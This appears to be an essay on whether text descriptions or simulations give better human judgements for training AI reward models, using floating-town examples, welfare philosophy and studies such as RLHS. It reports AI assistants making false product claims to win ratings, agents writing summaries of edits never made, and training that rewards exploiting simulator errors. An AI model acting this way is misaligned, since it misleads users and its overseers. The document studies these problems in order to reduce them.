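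A simulation isn't necessarily better at showing causes, even though it shows events in order. In *From Generation to Simulation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 200 works on world models, the systems that generate such simulations. They concluded that current models sample from the visual patterns in their training data and don't calculate what would physically happen. A generated mooring may hold in a storm because moorings in the training footage usually held. Only 6 of the 163 systems they examined let a user query the state of objects or physical quantities while the simulation runs, so a judge usually couldn't check how much load the mooring was carrying. She could check it in an engineer's hand-built simulation if the engineer had modelled the load.

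Much of the detail is also unstable. In *WorldRoamBench*, Xu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested more than ten interactive world models over 10 to 60 seconds of continuous movement and found none reliable in every respect. Some let the user pass through solid obstacles, and in most, a user who turned back often found a different scene. Newer models may do better, but a street that stays the same when the user returns can still be a guess about what the town would be like.

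Hertwig and Wulff point out that text isn't limited by time or place. It can tell people about things that haven't happened yet or that nobody will ever experience. But it needs an author, who has to reduce many experiences to a few symbols. Including something can distort a judgement, just as leaving it out can. Hertwig and Wulff describe research in which people rated events as more likely after being asked to imagine them. A paragraph about broken moorings could likewise make breakage seem more likely, even if it gave the correct odds.

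Readers may also be too trusting. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) models a speaker who can tell the truth about a fact, lie about it or leave it out, and a naive listener who assumes that anything the speaker mentions is very probably true. If such a listener can check a few statements, she has some protection against lies but less against omissions, because she may not know what to check.

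Lang and colleagues assume that the judge's observations depend on the world and that the AI can't alter those observations directly. This assumption fails if the AI in training also writes the description. In *VibeWorlding* (2026), AI agents built or edited 3D worlds and then summarised what they had done. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the summaries that the annotator rated most intelligent, but 69.2% of them contained factual errors, often descriptions of edits it had never made. Further training reduced the share of summaries with errors from 62.5% to 9.2% for one smaller model. A designer who gives judges a simulation with a written summary should therefore check the summary against the simulated world.

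### Two towns that look the same to a visitor

Suppose two floating towns have the same buildings, weather and cheerful residents. Anyone can leave the first town, but the company that owns the second town's platforms forbids leaving. Nobody tries to leave either town during an hour-long visit, so the two visits are identical.

Suppose a judge would value the free town at 100 and the captive one at −100, and believes that 90% of towns that look like this are free. After visiting either town, she values it at 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−100) = 80. If the sea wall is worth 50 to her, she prefers either town to the wall. Training an AI on her verdicts would not teach it to prefer the free town, and if the captive one is cheaper to run, any pressure to save money will favour it. If she instead read a description that included the sentence "Residents may not leave," she would put the captive town 150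 points below the wall.

A visitor to an interactive simulation could discover the rule by trying to buy a ferry ticket, if the designer had built it in. Otherwise, the generator would invent a ticket clerk whose answer might not reflect the rule. On Lang and Forré's account, a few visits in which judges discover the rule might be enough to teach an AI how much they care about it.

Deception is harder to discover. Suppose the residents stay willingly because officials have falsely told them that the mainland is under water. The visitor hears them talk about the drowned cities and has no reason to doubt them, since she doesn't know what the mainland will look like in thirty years either. She could find out only by leaving the town, and the simulation may not extend that far.

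Consciousness is even harder to judge from a visit. Suppose the residents of another town are machines that behave exactly like people but have no experiences. A visitor couldn't distinguish them from conscious residents through any conversation or experiment, because the two towns would produce the same observations whatever she did. More runs and better graphics wouldn't help. A written description could state whether the residents are conscious, but its author would have to know, and there is no agreed test for consciousness. The author can stipulate the answer in a thought experiment but would have to guess in a forecast.

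A contented neighbour in a simulation is also evidence of what the generator learned about such neighbours. The neighbour's smile shows how real residents would feel only if the generator predicts their feelings well.

### Two towns that look the same on paper

In the reverse case, two towns have identical one-page descriptions, with the same rents, laws, journey times and chance of a storm. The pumps under the main walkway are so loud in one town that people hurry past each other without talking, but quiet enough in the other that people stop to chat on their way home. The descriptions leave this out because nobody had thought about the pumps.

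Suppose a judge who knew about the pumps would value the quiet town at 90 and the loud one at 40. A reader who thinks quiet and loud pumps are equally likely would value each town at 65, while a visitor could tell the towns apart within minutes. An AI trained on readers' verdicts would have no reason to pay for quieter pumps, and it might accept louder ones to lower the rent, because the text mentions the rent but not the noise.

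Adding one sentence would fix this description too. But somebody made the rule against leaving and could have reported it, whereas the silence on the walkway is a side effect that someone has to discover before anyone can write it down. Simulation is most useful for finding such side effects.

But it can find them only if it has more information than the page contains. If a designer prompts a world generator with the same page for both towns, any difference between the two simulations is random. The generator's training data may include the fact that pumps are often loud, which could alert the designer to a problem, but the prompt doesn't specify which town has the loud ones. A judge who preferred one simulated town for its friendly walkway would then be basing her preference on a detail the generator invented. To show her the true difference, the simulator would need the engineers' plans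 and a way to compute the noise and how people respond to it.

A judge who gets both the page and an accurate visit can in principle tell apart any two futures that either medium alone would let her tell apart. She would learn about the ban on leaving from the page and about the pumps from the visit. It is less certain that she would use both, since adding numbers to the fly-through hardly changed people's valuations in Bateman and colleagues' coastal study. A designer could check by asking her, before she gives her verdict, whether residents may leave and what the walkway was like.

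## By what standard is one medium's judgement better?

If most readers prefer the floating town and most headset visitors prefer the sea wall, a developer can't tell from the votes alone which group to train on. She needs a separate standard, and there are at least five candidates, which can favour different media. She could ask whether the judges' beliefs about the future are accurate, whether their verdicts match the ratings of people who go on to live there, or whether their verdicts match real choices. She could also ask whether the verdicts stay the same over time and across media, or whether the judges still endorse them after reflection.

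### Accurate beliefs

A researcher can quiz judges after they have read about the town or visited it. How likely is the storm? How loud are the pumps? May residents leave? For questions about chance, a common measure is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability someone states and what happens (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't). If the true probability is p and the judge says q, her average score is

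p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Lower scores are better. The first part is the same for everyone, so only the second part separates one judge from another.

The storm has a 5% chance. A visitor who never saw a storm says 0%, which adds 0.0025 to her score. A reader who misremembers the figure as 15% adds 0.01, so the visitor is more accurate by this measure. But suppose both value calm years at 100, the storm at −300 and the wall at 85, as in the earlier example. The visitor values the town at 100 and wrongly prefers it to the wall, while the reader values it at 40 and correctly prefers the wall. The developer should care most about the errors that change verdicts, and what people value partly determines which errors do.

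Accuracy is still probably the best place to start, because people with different values can agree on whether the pumps are loud. It also settles some disputes. If visitors prefer the town because they wrongly believe residents are allowed to leave, their preference deserves little weight. But accuracy can't settle a dispute between two judges who hold all the same beliefs when one minds the damp more. And if nobody has built the town, the researcher can check beliefs only against the engineers' model, so a judge's answers could all match the model and still be wrong about the world.

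### Ratings from people who live there

A university could test the second standard on its halls of residence. Some new students would read about the halls and others would visit them by headset. A year later, the university would check which group had better predicted its own ratings of the halls.

Krister Bykvist makes a philosophical case for this standard in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*. He argues that how good a life is for you depends on how you feel about it while you are leading it, not on how you would have felt about it if you had never led it. On this view, the reader's and the visitor's reactions matter only as forecasts of how they would feel while living that life.

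Residents' ratings are an unstable standard, though. Schwarz and Strack (1999), in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, concluded that people form such reports on the spot from whatever information comes to mind, rather than reporting a stable inner state, so context strongly affects the answers. A survey that asked about damp just before life in general might get lower ratings than one that asked about the neighbours first.

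The results also depend on who answers the survey. A survey of existing towns would leave out the worst outcome, in which a storm has driven everyone out, because no residents would be left to ask. Residents might also give high ratings if officials have deceived them about the mainland.

### Real choices and steady answers

The experiment with real mice used the third standard, comparing what people said they would do with what they did. Real choices have consequences for the chooser, which discourages careless answers, but they can still be mistakes. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, although they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. If she chose to marry him, a medium that predicted her choice perfectly would have predicted a mistake.

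Real choices also depend on the medium through which people learn about their options. If most people who rent a flat have only read the brochure, judgements based on the brochure will predict their choices well, even if half of them regret renting it within a month.

Consistency is the easiest standard to test, because the researcher only has to ask again. It also limits how closely judgements can match any stable standard. If a judge's ratings in two sessions correlate at r, and the random errors in the sessions are unrelated, her ratings can't correlate with such a standard above √r. When r is 0.5, the limit is about 0.71. Low consistency is therefore a reason to distrust a medium, but high consistency is only a weak reason to trust one, because a judge can make the same error every time, such as ignoring the storm.

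Agreement between media has a similar weakness. If readers and visitors reach the same verdict, the developer can worry less about which medium she used, but both groups may have missed the same thing.

### Endorsement after reflection

The last candidate is to give a judge both the text and the simulation, show her any conflict between her verdicts, and ask her a week later which one she stands by. She might decide that she overreacted to the damp in the simulation, or that she hadn't taken the storm seriously when she read about it only as a percentage. None of the other standards lets her correct her own reactions like this.

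But she also has to reflect in some medium. If she rereads her notes, the considerations that are easy to write down may have an advantage. The standard also has to specify how much she must know and in what form. Philosophers have argued about both questions for decades, because many have wanted to define a person's good by what she would want if she knew enough.

### What a fully informed person would want

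According to full-information theories, what is good for a person is what she would want if she were fully informed. These theories are meant to repair the simpler idea that it is good for people to get what they want. In an example from *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong co-written by crazy88, someone wants to drink from a glass that he thinks holds water but that actually holds bleach.

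Sobel traces these theories to John Stuart Mill, who proposed asking people fully acquainted with two options which one they prefer. Richard Brandt developed the idea in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). On his account, a person tests her desires by repeatedly bringing the relevant facts to mind as vividly as she can, and the desires that survive are rational.

Peter Railton changed the question in 1986. Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her would already know and so wouldn't want to look. Railton therefore asked what the informed version would want for the ordinary one:

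x is good for A if A⁺ would want A to want x

Here A⁺ is the same person with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning. Philosophers often call A⁺ the ideal adviser.

David Enoch has questioned whether these theories can explain why informed desires are a better guide than uninformed ones. Charging a watch's battery makes sense, he points out, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, whatever it showed would be right. Enoch argues that the same is true of desires if they make things good, so people who hold that view have no good reason to improve the desires first.

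Sobel replies that a desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, a desire for something else. Someone who wants the floating town because she imagines its flats are dry wants a different town from the one on offer. Sobel compares informing her to having tasters clear their palates between flavours in a fair test of ice creams. The organisers can see why clearing palates improves the test without knowing which flavour will win.

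If Sobel is right, a medium improves a judgement when it gives the judge a more accurate idea of what the option would be like, including how it would feel. That supports using a headset to convey the real noise of the pumps, but it doesn't support adding invented details, even if they move her more.

### The same facts in different forms

David Velleman argued in 1988 that the same facts can move a person differently depending on how they are represented. A judge could learn about the storm from a percentage, a map of the flooded platforms or a film of a family climbing into a boat, and all three could be accurate. If she wants the town after seeing the map and the wall after seeing the film, there is no single answer to what she would want if fully informed.

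Brandt's requirement of vividness doesn't solve this, because a designer could make either the storm or thirty years of pleasant breakfasts vivid, and would still have to decide how much of each to show.

He could instead give her every accurate representation he can think of. That would at least stop him from choosing only the one that favours his preferred answer. But she would still see them in some order, and her verdict might depend on that order.

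Another reply is that some questions have no answer. A reader commenting on *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern's outline of this debate, compared the problem to baldness. A good theory of well-being needn't rank every pair of lives, just as a good definition of baldness needn't classify every head. If some informed versions of a person recommend one life and some recommend the other, perhaps neither is better for her. A developer who took this view would first remove any disagreement caused by missing or false information. She would then treat any remaining disagreement as a reason for the AI to be unsure, instead of choosing a medium to break the tie.

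### Learning by report or by living each life

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel asked how the fully informed person could get her information. She could receive a report about each possible life, or she could live each one.

A reader can learn a fact from a report without grasping its importance. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, quotes Sobel's claim that we may be "dead to the import" of facts we already know until we have certain "revelatory experiences". A man may know that his town could flood, and what he would lose, but realise how much he cares only when he carries his daughter's bed upstairs. If some facts are like this, even a perfect written description doesn't fully convey their importance.

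Living each life causes a different problem, because if the person remembers the earlier lives, they will affect her experience of the later ones. Sobel's example is a first kiss. Someone who has already experienced a few of her possible first kisses can't experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone.

She could lose her memory before each life and get all her memories back at the end. The LessWrong post sets out Sobel's objections to this amnesia model. The person who compares the lives has a very different outlook from the people who lived them, so she may misjudge what they enjoyed. The process might drive her insane. She might conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead, because ordinary life compares so badly with what she has known. Someone might similarly undervalue life after a brain injury by comparing it with life before. Since her outlook would change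 over time, her informed selves might give conflicting advice.

A judge who visits ten simulated towns has a mild version of the first problem. The damp may shock her in the first town and seem normal by the tenth. The designer can't erase her memory, but he can have different judges start with different towns and measure how much the order matters.

Gwern replies that Sobel's objections depend on the informed judge never making a mistake, which is too much to ask of anyone. He also describes a 2006 thesis in which Stephen Campbell has the informed person compare lives in pairs, with two points for a win and one for a tie. If she can't choose between X and Y or between Y and Z, but is sure that X is better than Z, the scores are 3, 2 and 1. The ranking is rough, but so are most everyday comparisons. Campbell makes the task easier by asking which life is more satisfying, whereas Railton asks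 what the adviser would want, which can include things other than satisfaction.

The LessWrong post distinguishes defining what is good for someone from estimating it. A definition has to give the right answer in every case, while an estimate only has to be good enough. The post is about coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. It suggests simulating many versions of a person that have developed differently, and letting them vote and trade. No version would then need amnesia, although none would have lived every life.

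This is the most useful reply for someone training a reward model, because she needs only an estimate. She can then treat Sobel's objections as sources of error to reduce. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) takes a similarly practical approach to economics, arguing that welfare economists may rely on informed preferences despite significant conceptual and practical challenges.

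### Does the informed person still speak for the original one?

Connie Rosati made two further arguments against full-information theories in 1995, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. One is that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her ideal adviser must be able to empathise with the friends to understand how this hurts them. If the woman can't empathise with them herself, she may be unmoved by the adviser's wish that she be gentler. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary self who is obsessed with chocolate wants her to.

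Rosati also argues that the adviser may have no standpoint of her own. Your preferences stay the same whether you eat liquorice or peach ice cream. But a life of sympathy for others and a life of obtuseness produce different people, and it takes a certain sort of person to appreciate either. Someone changeable enough to appreciate both fully might have no settled personality on which to base a preference.

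Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He adds that her arguments apply to theories in which the adviser knows everything about the options. If the adviser knew only what this particular person can know, Rosati might accept the result. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers the related complaint that these theories identify a person with her current motivations and so can't help her decide what kind of person to be. He argues that her ideals are already among her motivations.

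Norlin's more modest version seems the better model for a judge. A simulation informs the blunt woman if it helps her notice that her friends go quiet when she speaks, but one that gives her a capacity for empathy she never had changes her as a judge as well as changing her beliefs. That may be an improvement, but the developer can't then describe her new verdict as what she valued all along.

### Experiences that change the person who has them

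L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises similar problems for ordinary decisions, such as whether to have a child. As Villiger sets out the argument, a person who chooses rationally by expected value must first give each possible outcome a value. Part of that value is what living the outcome would be like for her, which she works out by imagining it. But she can't imagine a kind of experience she has never had, so she can't assign the value or complete the calculation.

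Paul's simplest example is a fruit, the durian. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, she argues that you can't learn what durian tastes like, or how much you would value the taste, from hearing that it smells like dead rats or that people either love it or despise it. Tasting it changes what you know, but having a child may also change what you want, which raises the question of whether to decide by your present or later preferences.

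Paul suggests basing the choice on whether you want to discover what the experience is like, however it turns out. Villiger reports that this suggestion was not widely accepted. It doesn't help someone choose between two transformative options. And if an unknown experience could be good or bad enough to outweigh everything a person knows about her options, it could also outweigh the value of discovery.

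Many critics think the problem is less severe. In standard decision theory, an unfamiliar experience is just another thing to be uncertain about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Elizabeth Harman's reply that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul answers that such a person may already have had the transformative experience. Amy Kind thinks the difference is one of degree, so a person with a good imagination could build on the experience of babysitting to imagine parenthood.

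Villiger cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022), which found that people predict their feelings about transformative events no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This counts against treating transformative choices as a special case, but it doesn't show that people predict their feelings well, because they could be equally bad at both.

An immersive simulation could partly solve Paul's problem of imagination by giving a judge experiences she can't imagine, such as the sound of water under her bedroom floor. An hour in the simulation won't show her what it is like to have raised children in the town and buried her parents at sea. If a simulation ever could, it might also change her preferences, which would worsen the other problem Paul raises. The developer would then be collecting the verdict of someone with different preferences from the person who put on the headset.

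### Asking someone who has been there

Some of Paul's critics think a person can rely on testimony from people who have had the experience. Paul thinks a choice made this way wouldn't be authentic, because the person wouldn't have imagined the outcome from her own point of view. But if the aim is only to predict how someone will feel, testimony can work better than imagination.

Gilbert and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, tested this in two experiments. In the first, undergraduate women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a male student. According to *Time*, some got a photograph of the man and a short profile (age, height, home town and favourite things), while others got only the rating, from 1 to 100, that another woman had given her own date with him. The abstract gives a sample of 25, but *Time* reports that 33 women took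 part, so perhaps the other eight only supplied ratings. In the second experiment, 88 undergraduates predicted how they would feel about an evaluation by their peers.

In both experiments, people predicted their own reactions more accurately when they knew only how another student had reacted than when they had information about the event itself. Participants and independent judges both expected the opposite. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) puts the improvement in accuracy at 30 to 60 percent.

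Gilbert and colleagues call the photograph and profile "simulation information", because the women used them to imagine the date. The experiments are evidence against relying on imagination, but they didn't test computer simulations. They nevertheless undermine the assumption that a judge always does best to look for herself. After an hour in the floating town, she still has to imagine the next thirty years, and a resident's rating might predict her eventual happiness better than she can.

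How well this works depends on how similar people's reactions are. Suppose ratings of an experience have the same average and the same standard deviation, σ, for everyone, and that two people's ratings have a correlation of r. If one person uses the other's rating as her forecast, her typical error is

σ√(2(1 − r))

With σ at 20 points and r at 0.8, the error is about 13 points. With r at 0.2 it is about 25, which is worse than the 20 points she would get by always guessing the average. Copying someone else's rating beats guessing the average only when r is above 0.5. The students in these experiments came from the same social network, which probably helped. A wheelchair user on the outermost platform would learn much less from a neighbour who can walk everywhere.

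Sarah Moss makes a related point in defence of Paul, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Suppose half of the people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural can't use one half as her own chance of finding the experience miraculous. With a new kind of town, nobody yet knows which differences between residents will matter.

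The floating town has no residents to ask, either. A developer could ask people who live on houseboats, or pass one visitor's rating on to the next judge, but both would be substitutes for what Gilbert and colleagues tested. They also measured immediate reactions to brief events, so their results apply mainly to the second standard, how people would rate a future once they were in it. For towns that already exist, a researcher could have one group read a page, another visit by headset, and a third see a single resident's rating. If the third group best predicted how its members felt after moving in, the resident's rating would be a better guide to those feelings than either the page or the headset.

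## What happens when AI is trained on judgements of simulated outcomes?

Researchers have trained AI systems on people's judgements of simulated behaviour since at least 2017, though the simulations have been short and the tasks simple. In more recent work, judges see the simulated consequences of an AI's advice before rating the advice, which is closer to judging a future. Language models do most of the judging in that work, so it also matters whether those models, like people, treat stated odds and observed outcomes differently.

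### From video clips to imagined events

Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do repeated backflips using 900 comparisons of short clips, made in less than an hour. Raters needed a while to work out what was happening in a clip, and longer clips improved the reward model more per clip but less per frame. The researchers also found that people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. This counts against showing a judge extra disasters and correcting for the excess afterwards, because the correction needs a score for every run.

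Feedback also had to continue throughout training. When the researchers supplied it all at the start, the AI playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it kept the same rally going endlessly.

Those clips showed things the AI had actually done in its environment. An AI that learns only this way has to drive off a cliff before anyone can tell it not to. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, asked about imagined events instead. They trained a model to predict how the environment responds to actions, then had a computer search for sequences of events worth asking about. These included sequences that the reward model was unsure of, or scored very high or very low. The computer chose each sequence τ to maximise

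J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J(τ) measures how useful the question would be, p(τ) is how probable the sequence is according to the predictive model, and λ sets how much realism counts. The best setting varied. In a driving game, the most realistic sequences worked best. In a navigation task, the AI learned about a trap only when the computer ignored realism, because the trap was in a place the AI rarely reached.

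In that task, the finished AI never entered the trap, while AIs trained on real events failed 75% of the time. The researchers designed the task so that realistic questions would fail. Their users were programs that always gave the correct label, so the experiments don't show whether people can make sense of imagined events.

With this method, showing rare disasters often needn't make them seem likely to the AI, because the user labels each step of a sequence and the AI gets the odds from the predictive model. But the users could only call a step good, neutral or unsafe, and the researchers decided what each label was worth. An unsafe step took off 10 points in the navigation task and 1 point in the driving game. For the floating town, a developer needs to learn from the judges themselves how bad the storm is compared with the calm years.

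In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried the method with real people. An AI had to collect apples in a 3D world without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the world, which gave a model enough data to generate video of it. Contractors spent another 10 hours drawing curves to show how good each moment of the generated video was.

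Training this way involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard trial and error, and all of those falls happened when contractors made mistakes while exploring. The AI ate two of the three apples on average. An AI trained by trial and error ate all three, but it fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid falling.

Rare events were a problem here too, because only about 10 of the first 500 generated videos showed the AI eating an apple. When contractors only labelled moments as good, neutral or unsafe, the AI barely learned to eat apples. The curves worked better because they also showed whether the AI was getting closer to one.

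The researchers told the contractors what to reward, so the experiment tested whether people can convey a known goal through generated video, but didn't test what they value. The labelling was also slow. A clip of 50 steps, which lasts less than a second at normal speed, took about 90 seconds to mark up. At that rate, an hour in the floating town would take 108 hours. Rahtz and colleagues also assume that people can recognise an unsafe state, and they warn that this may not hold for future AI systems. In the floating town, for example, people wouldn't see moorings rusting below the waterline.

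### Foresight and hindsight

An AI's advice is also hard to judge, because its value depends on what happens after someone acts on it. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a shop's AI assistant which ones have it. If she rates the assistant right after the conversation, her rating depends on how well she expects the purchase to turn out. The assistant can therefore earn a high rating by advising her well or by raising her expectations.

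Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed hindsight simulation as a remedy. (This is a different Liang from the one who replicated the village experiments.) Let s be the state of the world, such as which televisions really have 8K, and let z be the shopper's state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is how well things go for her on average if the world is s and she acts on z. The foresight value is what she expects:

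V_foresight = Σ b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

where b(s | z) is the probability she gives to s. The hindsight value uses a simulator's probabilities instead:

V_hindsight = Σ P(s) × EU(s, z)

where P(s) is the probability the simulator gives to s without any information from the conversation. The assistant's answer affects both values through what the shopper does next, as it should. It affects the probabilities only in the foresight value.

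Suppose the shop's data don't include one television's resolution, and 10% of such televisions have 8K. A purchase is worth 1 to the shopper if it meets her requirement and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the assistant claims the television has 8K, she becomes 95% sure that it does.

| Assistant's answer | What she does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has 8K | buys it | 0.90 | −0.80 |
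| The resolution isn't listed | buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

Training on foresight rewards the false claim, and training on hindsight rewards the honest answer.

Liang and colleagues point out that the simulator can be wrong without giving the assistant a reason to mislead, because nothing the assistant says changes the simulator's errors. But if the simulator wrongly put the chance of 8K at 60%, the false claim would have a hindsight value of +0.20, and training would favour it again.

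They also proved that a judge who sees far enough ahead gets close to the right comparison. Suppose each year counts γ times as much as the year before, and a year's value always lies between r_min and r_max. Looking N years ahead then misjudges the difference between two answers by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

If each year is worth between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9 and the simulation covers thirty years, the error is at most about 0.4 out of a maximum total value of 10. With γ at 0.99, the error could be as large as 73 out of 100. The guarantee is therefore reassuring only to someone who cares fairly little about what happens after the simulation ends.

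### Training the shop assistants

Liang and colleagues tested the method on assistants that advised customers about products, restaurants and online courses. Each customer had one firm requirement and chose among three options, but only the assistant could see a table of the options' features. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the assistants of two shops, decided what to buy, and judged which shop had served it better. In the hindsight version, it saw whether its purchase met the requirement before judging the shops.

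The researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each kind of advice and used 10,000 of them to train smaller models as assistants. They then measured what they called true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something unsuitable scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. In one example, the televisions with 8K resolution cost $1,438 and $1,860, so buying the more expensive one scores 0.77. The assistant trained on immediate feedback recommended a third television as the cheapest with 8K, though its resolution wasn't listed.

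The table gives results for one of the assistants, Llama-2-7B, with customers' ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

| When the AI judge gave feedback in training | Customer's rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback produced a shopping assistant that customers liked but that served them badly. The type of feedback also affected performance outside shopping. On a general test of factual accuracy, another assistant, Llama-3-8B, averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight feedback.

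### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and one on hindsight. Each person got a requirement for the item, questioned the assistant, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the item, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

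| Measure | Standard training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The last three differences are far too large to be due to chance. The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant.

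This is good evidence that judges should learn what happened before they rate advice, at least when the adviser could mislead them. It is much weaker evidence that simulation works better than text. Each outcome was a written statement of whether the item met the requirement, so the study didn't test immersive simulation. A correct list of features, shown before the rating, would have exposed the same false claims, but the study had no group that received one.

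The 200 people tested the assistants but did not help train them. An AI judge helped with the training, and to check it, the researchers showed each of ten pairs of shops to 30 people. The judge agreed with the majority on all ten pairs. That is a small sample, since a judge that agreed with the majority only three-quarters of the time would still have about a 6% chance of matching it on all ten. The check also counts a majority of 16 to 14 the same as a unanimous one, so it could hide a lot of disagreement among people.

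True utility is the hardest part to apply to a new kind of future. The researchers could calculate it because they had assigned the requirement and written the table of features. Nobody can look up whether the floating town meets its residents' requirements, and the residents may not know their requirements until they have lived there.

The shops also didn't involve rare disasters. If each judge of the town saw one simulated outcome, most would see no storm, as with a single headset visit. Counting their votes wouldn't give the hindsight value, which is an average over all the outcomes.

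Judging by hindsight can also leave out the alternatives. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained assistant mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. The simulated outcome would have confirmed that the racks were adjustable, so the feedback would not have penalised the omission. The same could happen with a judge who sees how the floating town turned out but is never shown the sea wall.

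### If the AI also builds the simulation

In one version of the experiment, the assistant's own model simulated the outcomes. It was less accurate than the larger model, but true utility was still positive, at 0.12. So the method can still work when an AI helps to simulate the consequences of its own actions.

The protection depends on keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. If a language model has just read that a television has 8K, it may well simulate one that does. Liang and colleagues also collected their comparisons before training on them, so the training couldn't alter the simulated outcomes. The endless Pong rallies suggest that a longer project would probably need fresh feedback as the AI changed. If the newly trained AI simulated the next round of outcomes, any habit of pleasing judges that it had learned could carry over into the simulations. A developer could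 avoid this by running the simulations on a copy of the model from before training.

Unlike with the shops, simulating a new kind of future requires using the AI's output, because that output is the plan to be simulated. The developer can remove the sales talk and pass on only the engineering drawings, but the AI still chooses which plan to submit. Suppose it considers 100 equally good plans, and the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The plan with the highest simulated score will, on average, seem about 25 points better than it is. Training on judgements of such plans would reward the AI for finding the simulator's mistakes, even if it had no access to the simulator's code.

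Reddy and colleagues had a related problem in the driving game. When the computer searched freely for useful sequences, it produced incomprehensible ones, so they had to restrict the search. For the town, rerunning the winning plan in a separately built simulator would remove most of the 25 points, as long as the two simulators didn't have the same mistakes.

### Do AI judges show the gap themselves?

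The AI judge in the shops only had to notice whether a purchase was suitable. An AI judge of the floating town would also have to weigh a 5% chance of a storm, and its verdict might depend on whether it saw the odds or a record of simulated runs.

Ge and colleagues found a large gap in conversational models, which were also sensitive to which option came first and to whether the prompt asked for a reason. The gap was small in leading reasoning models such as GPT-5.1. But open reasoning models from the Qwen and Olmo families moved a long way from maximising expected payoff when they got lists of past payoffs instead of stated odds, though the larger versions moved less. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge will be consistent just because it was trained to reason.

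The evidence comes from only three pairs of gambles, each with a version for gains and one for losses, and no outcome in them had a probability below 10%. Sampling error may also explain some of the change. One pair offers a 33% chance of 100 or a 34% chance of 96. Their expected values are 33 and 32.64, so a list of 20 payoffs can easily make the worse option look better. A model that averaged each list would then switch options without weighting anything differently. Many of the models came closer to maximising expected payoff with lists of 100 than with lists of 20, which fits this explanation.

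In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had 110 people and two small models choose repeatedly between two options for 100 rounds, with full feedback. In two of the four tasks, one option always paid 0 and the other was risky. The table shows how often each group chose the risky option. The ranges for the models cover two ways of giving them the history of earlier rounds.

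| Risky option | Expected value | People | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of 1, 10% chance of −10 | −0.1 | 71% | 82–90% | 74–85% |
| 90% chance of −1, 10% chance of 10 | 0.1 | 28% | 33–49% | 14–16% |

People and models both chose as if they gave the rare outcome too little weight. The experiment had no version with stated odds, so it shows how the models chose from experience but doesn't measure the description-experience gap.

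The models seem to have reached the same result in a cruder way than people. A rule of picking whichever option had paid more in the last round matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices on average, but only 67% of people's. After a loss of 10, the models mostly avoided the risky option for only one round before returning to it. They favoured recent outcomes this strongly even when every prompt contained the full record, from which they could have worked out the averages. People reacted least to a rare outcome three rounds after it happened, then became more sensitive to it again. Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that people were looking for patterns in the sequence.

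An AI judge with this habit could watch 20 runs of the floating town and in effect judge only the last one. It would then approve of the town 95% of the time, however terrible the storm was. The two models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. GPT-5.1's steady choices suggest that stronger models handle a record of outcomes better, but GPT-5.1 read each list all at once and made one choice, so it may not do as well when outcomes arrive one by one.

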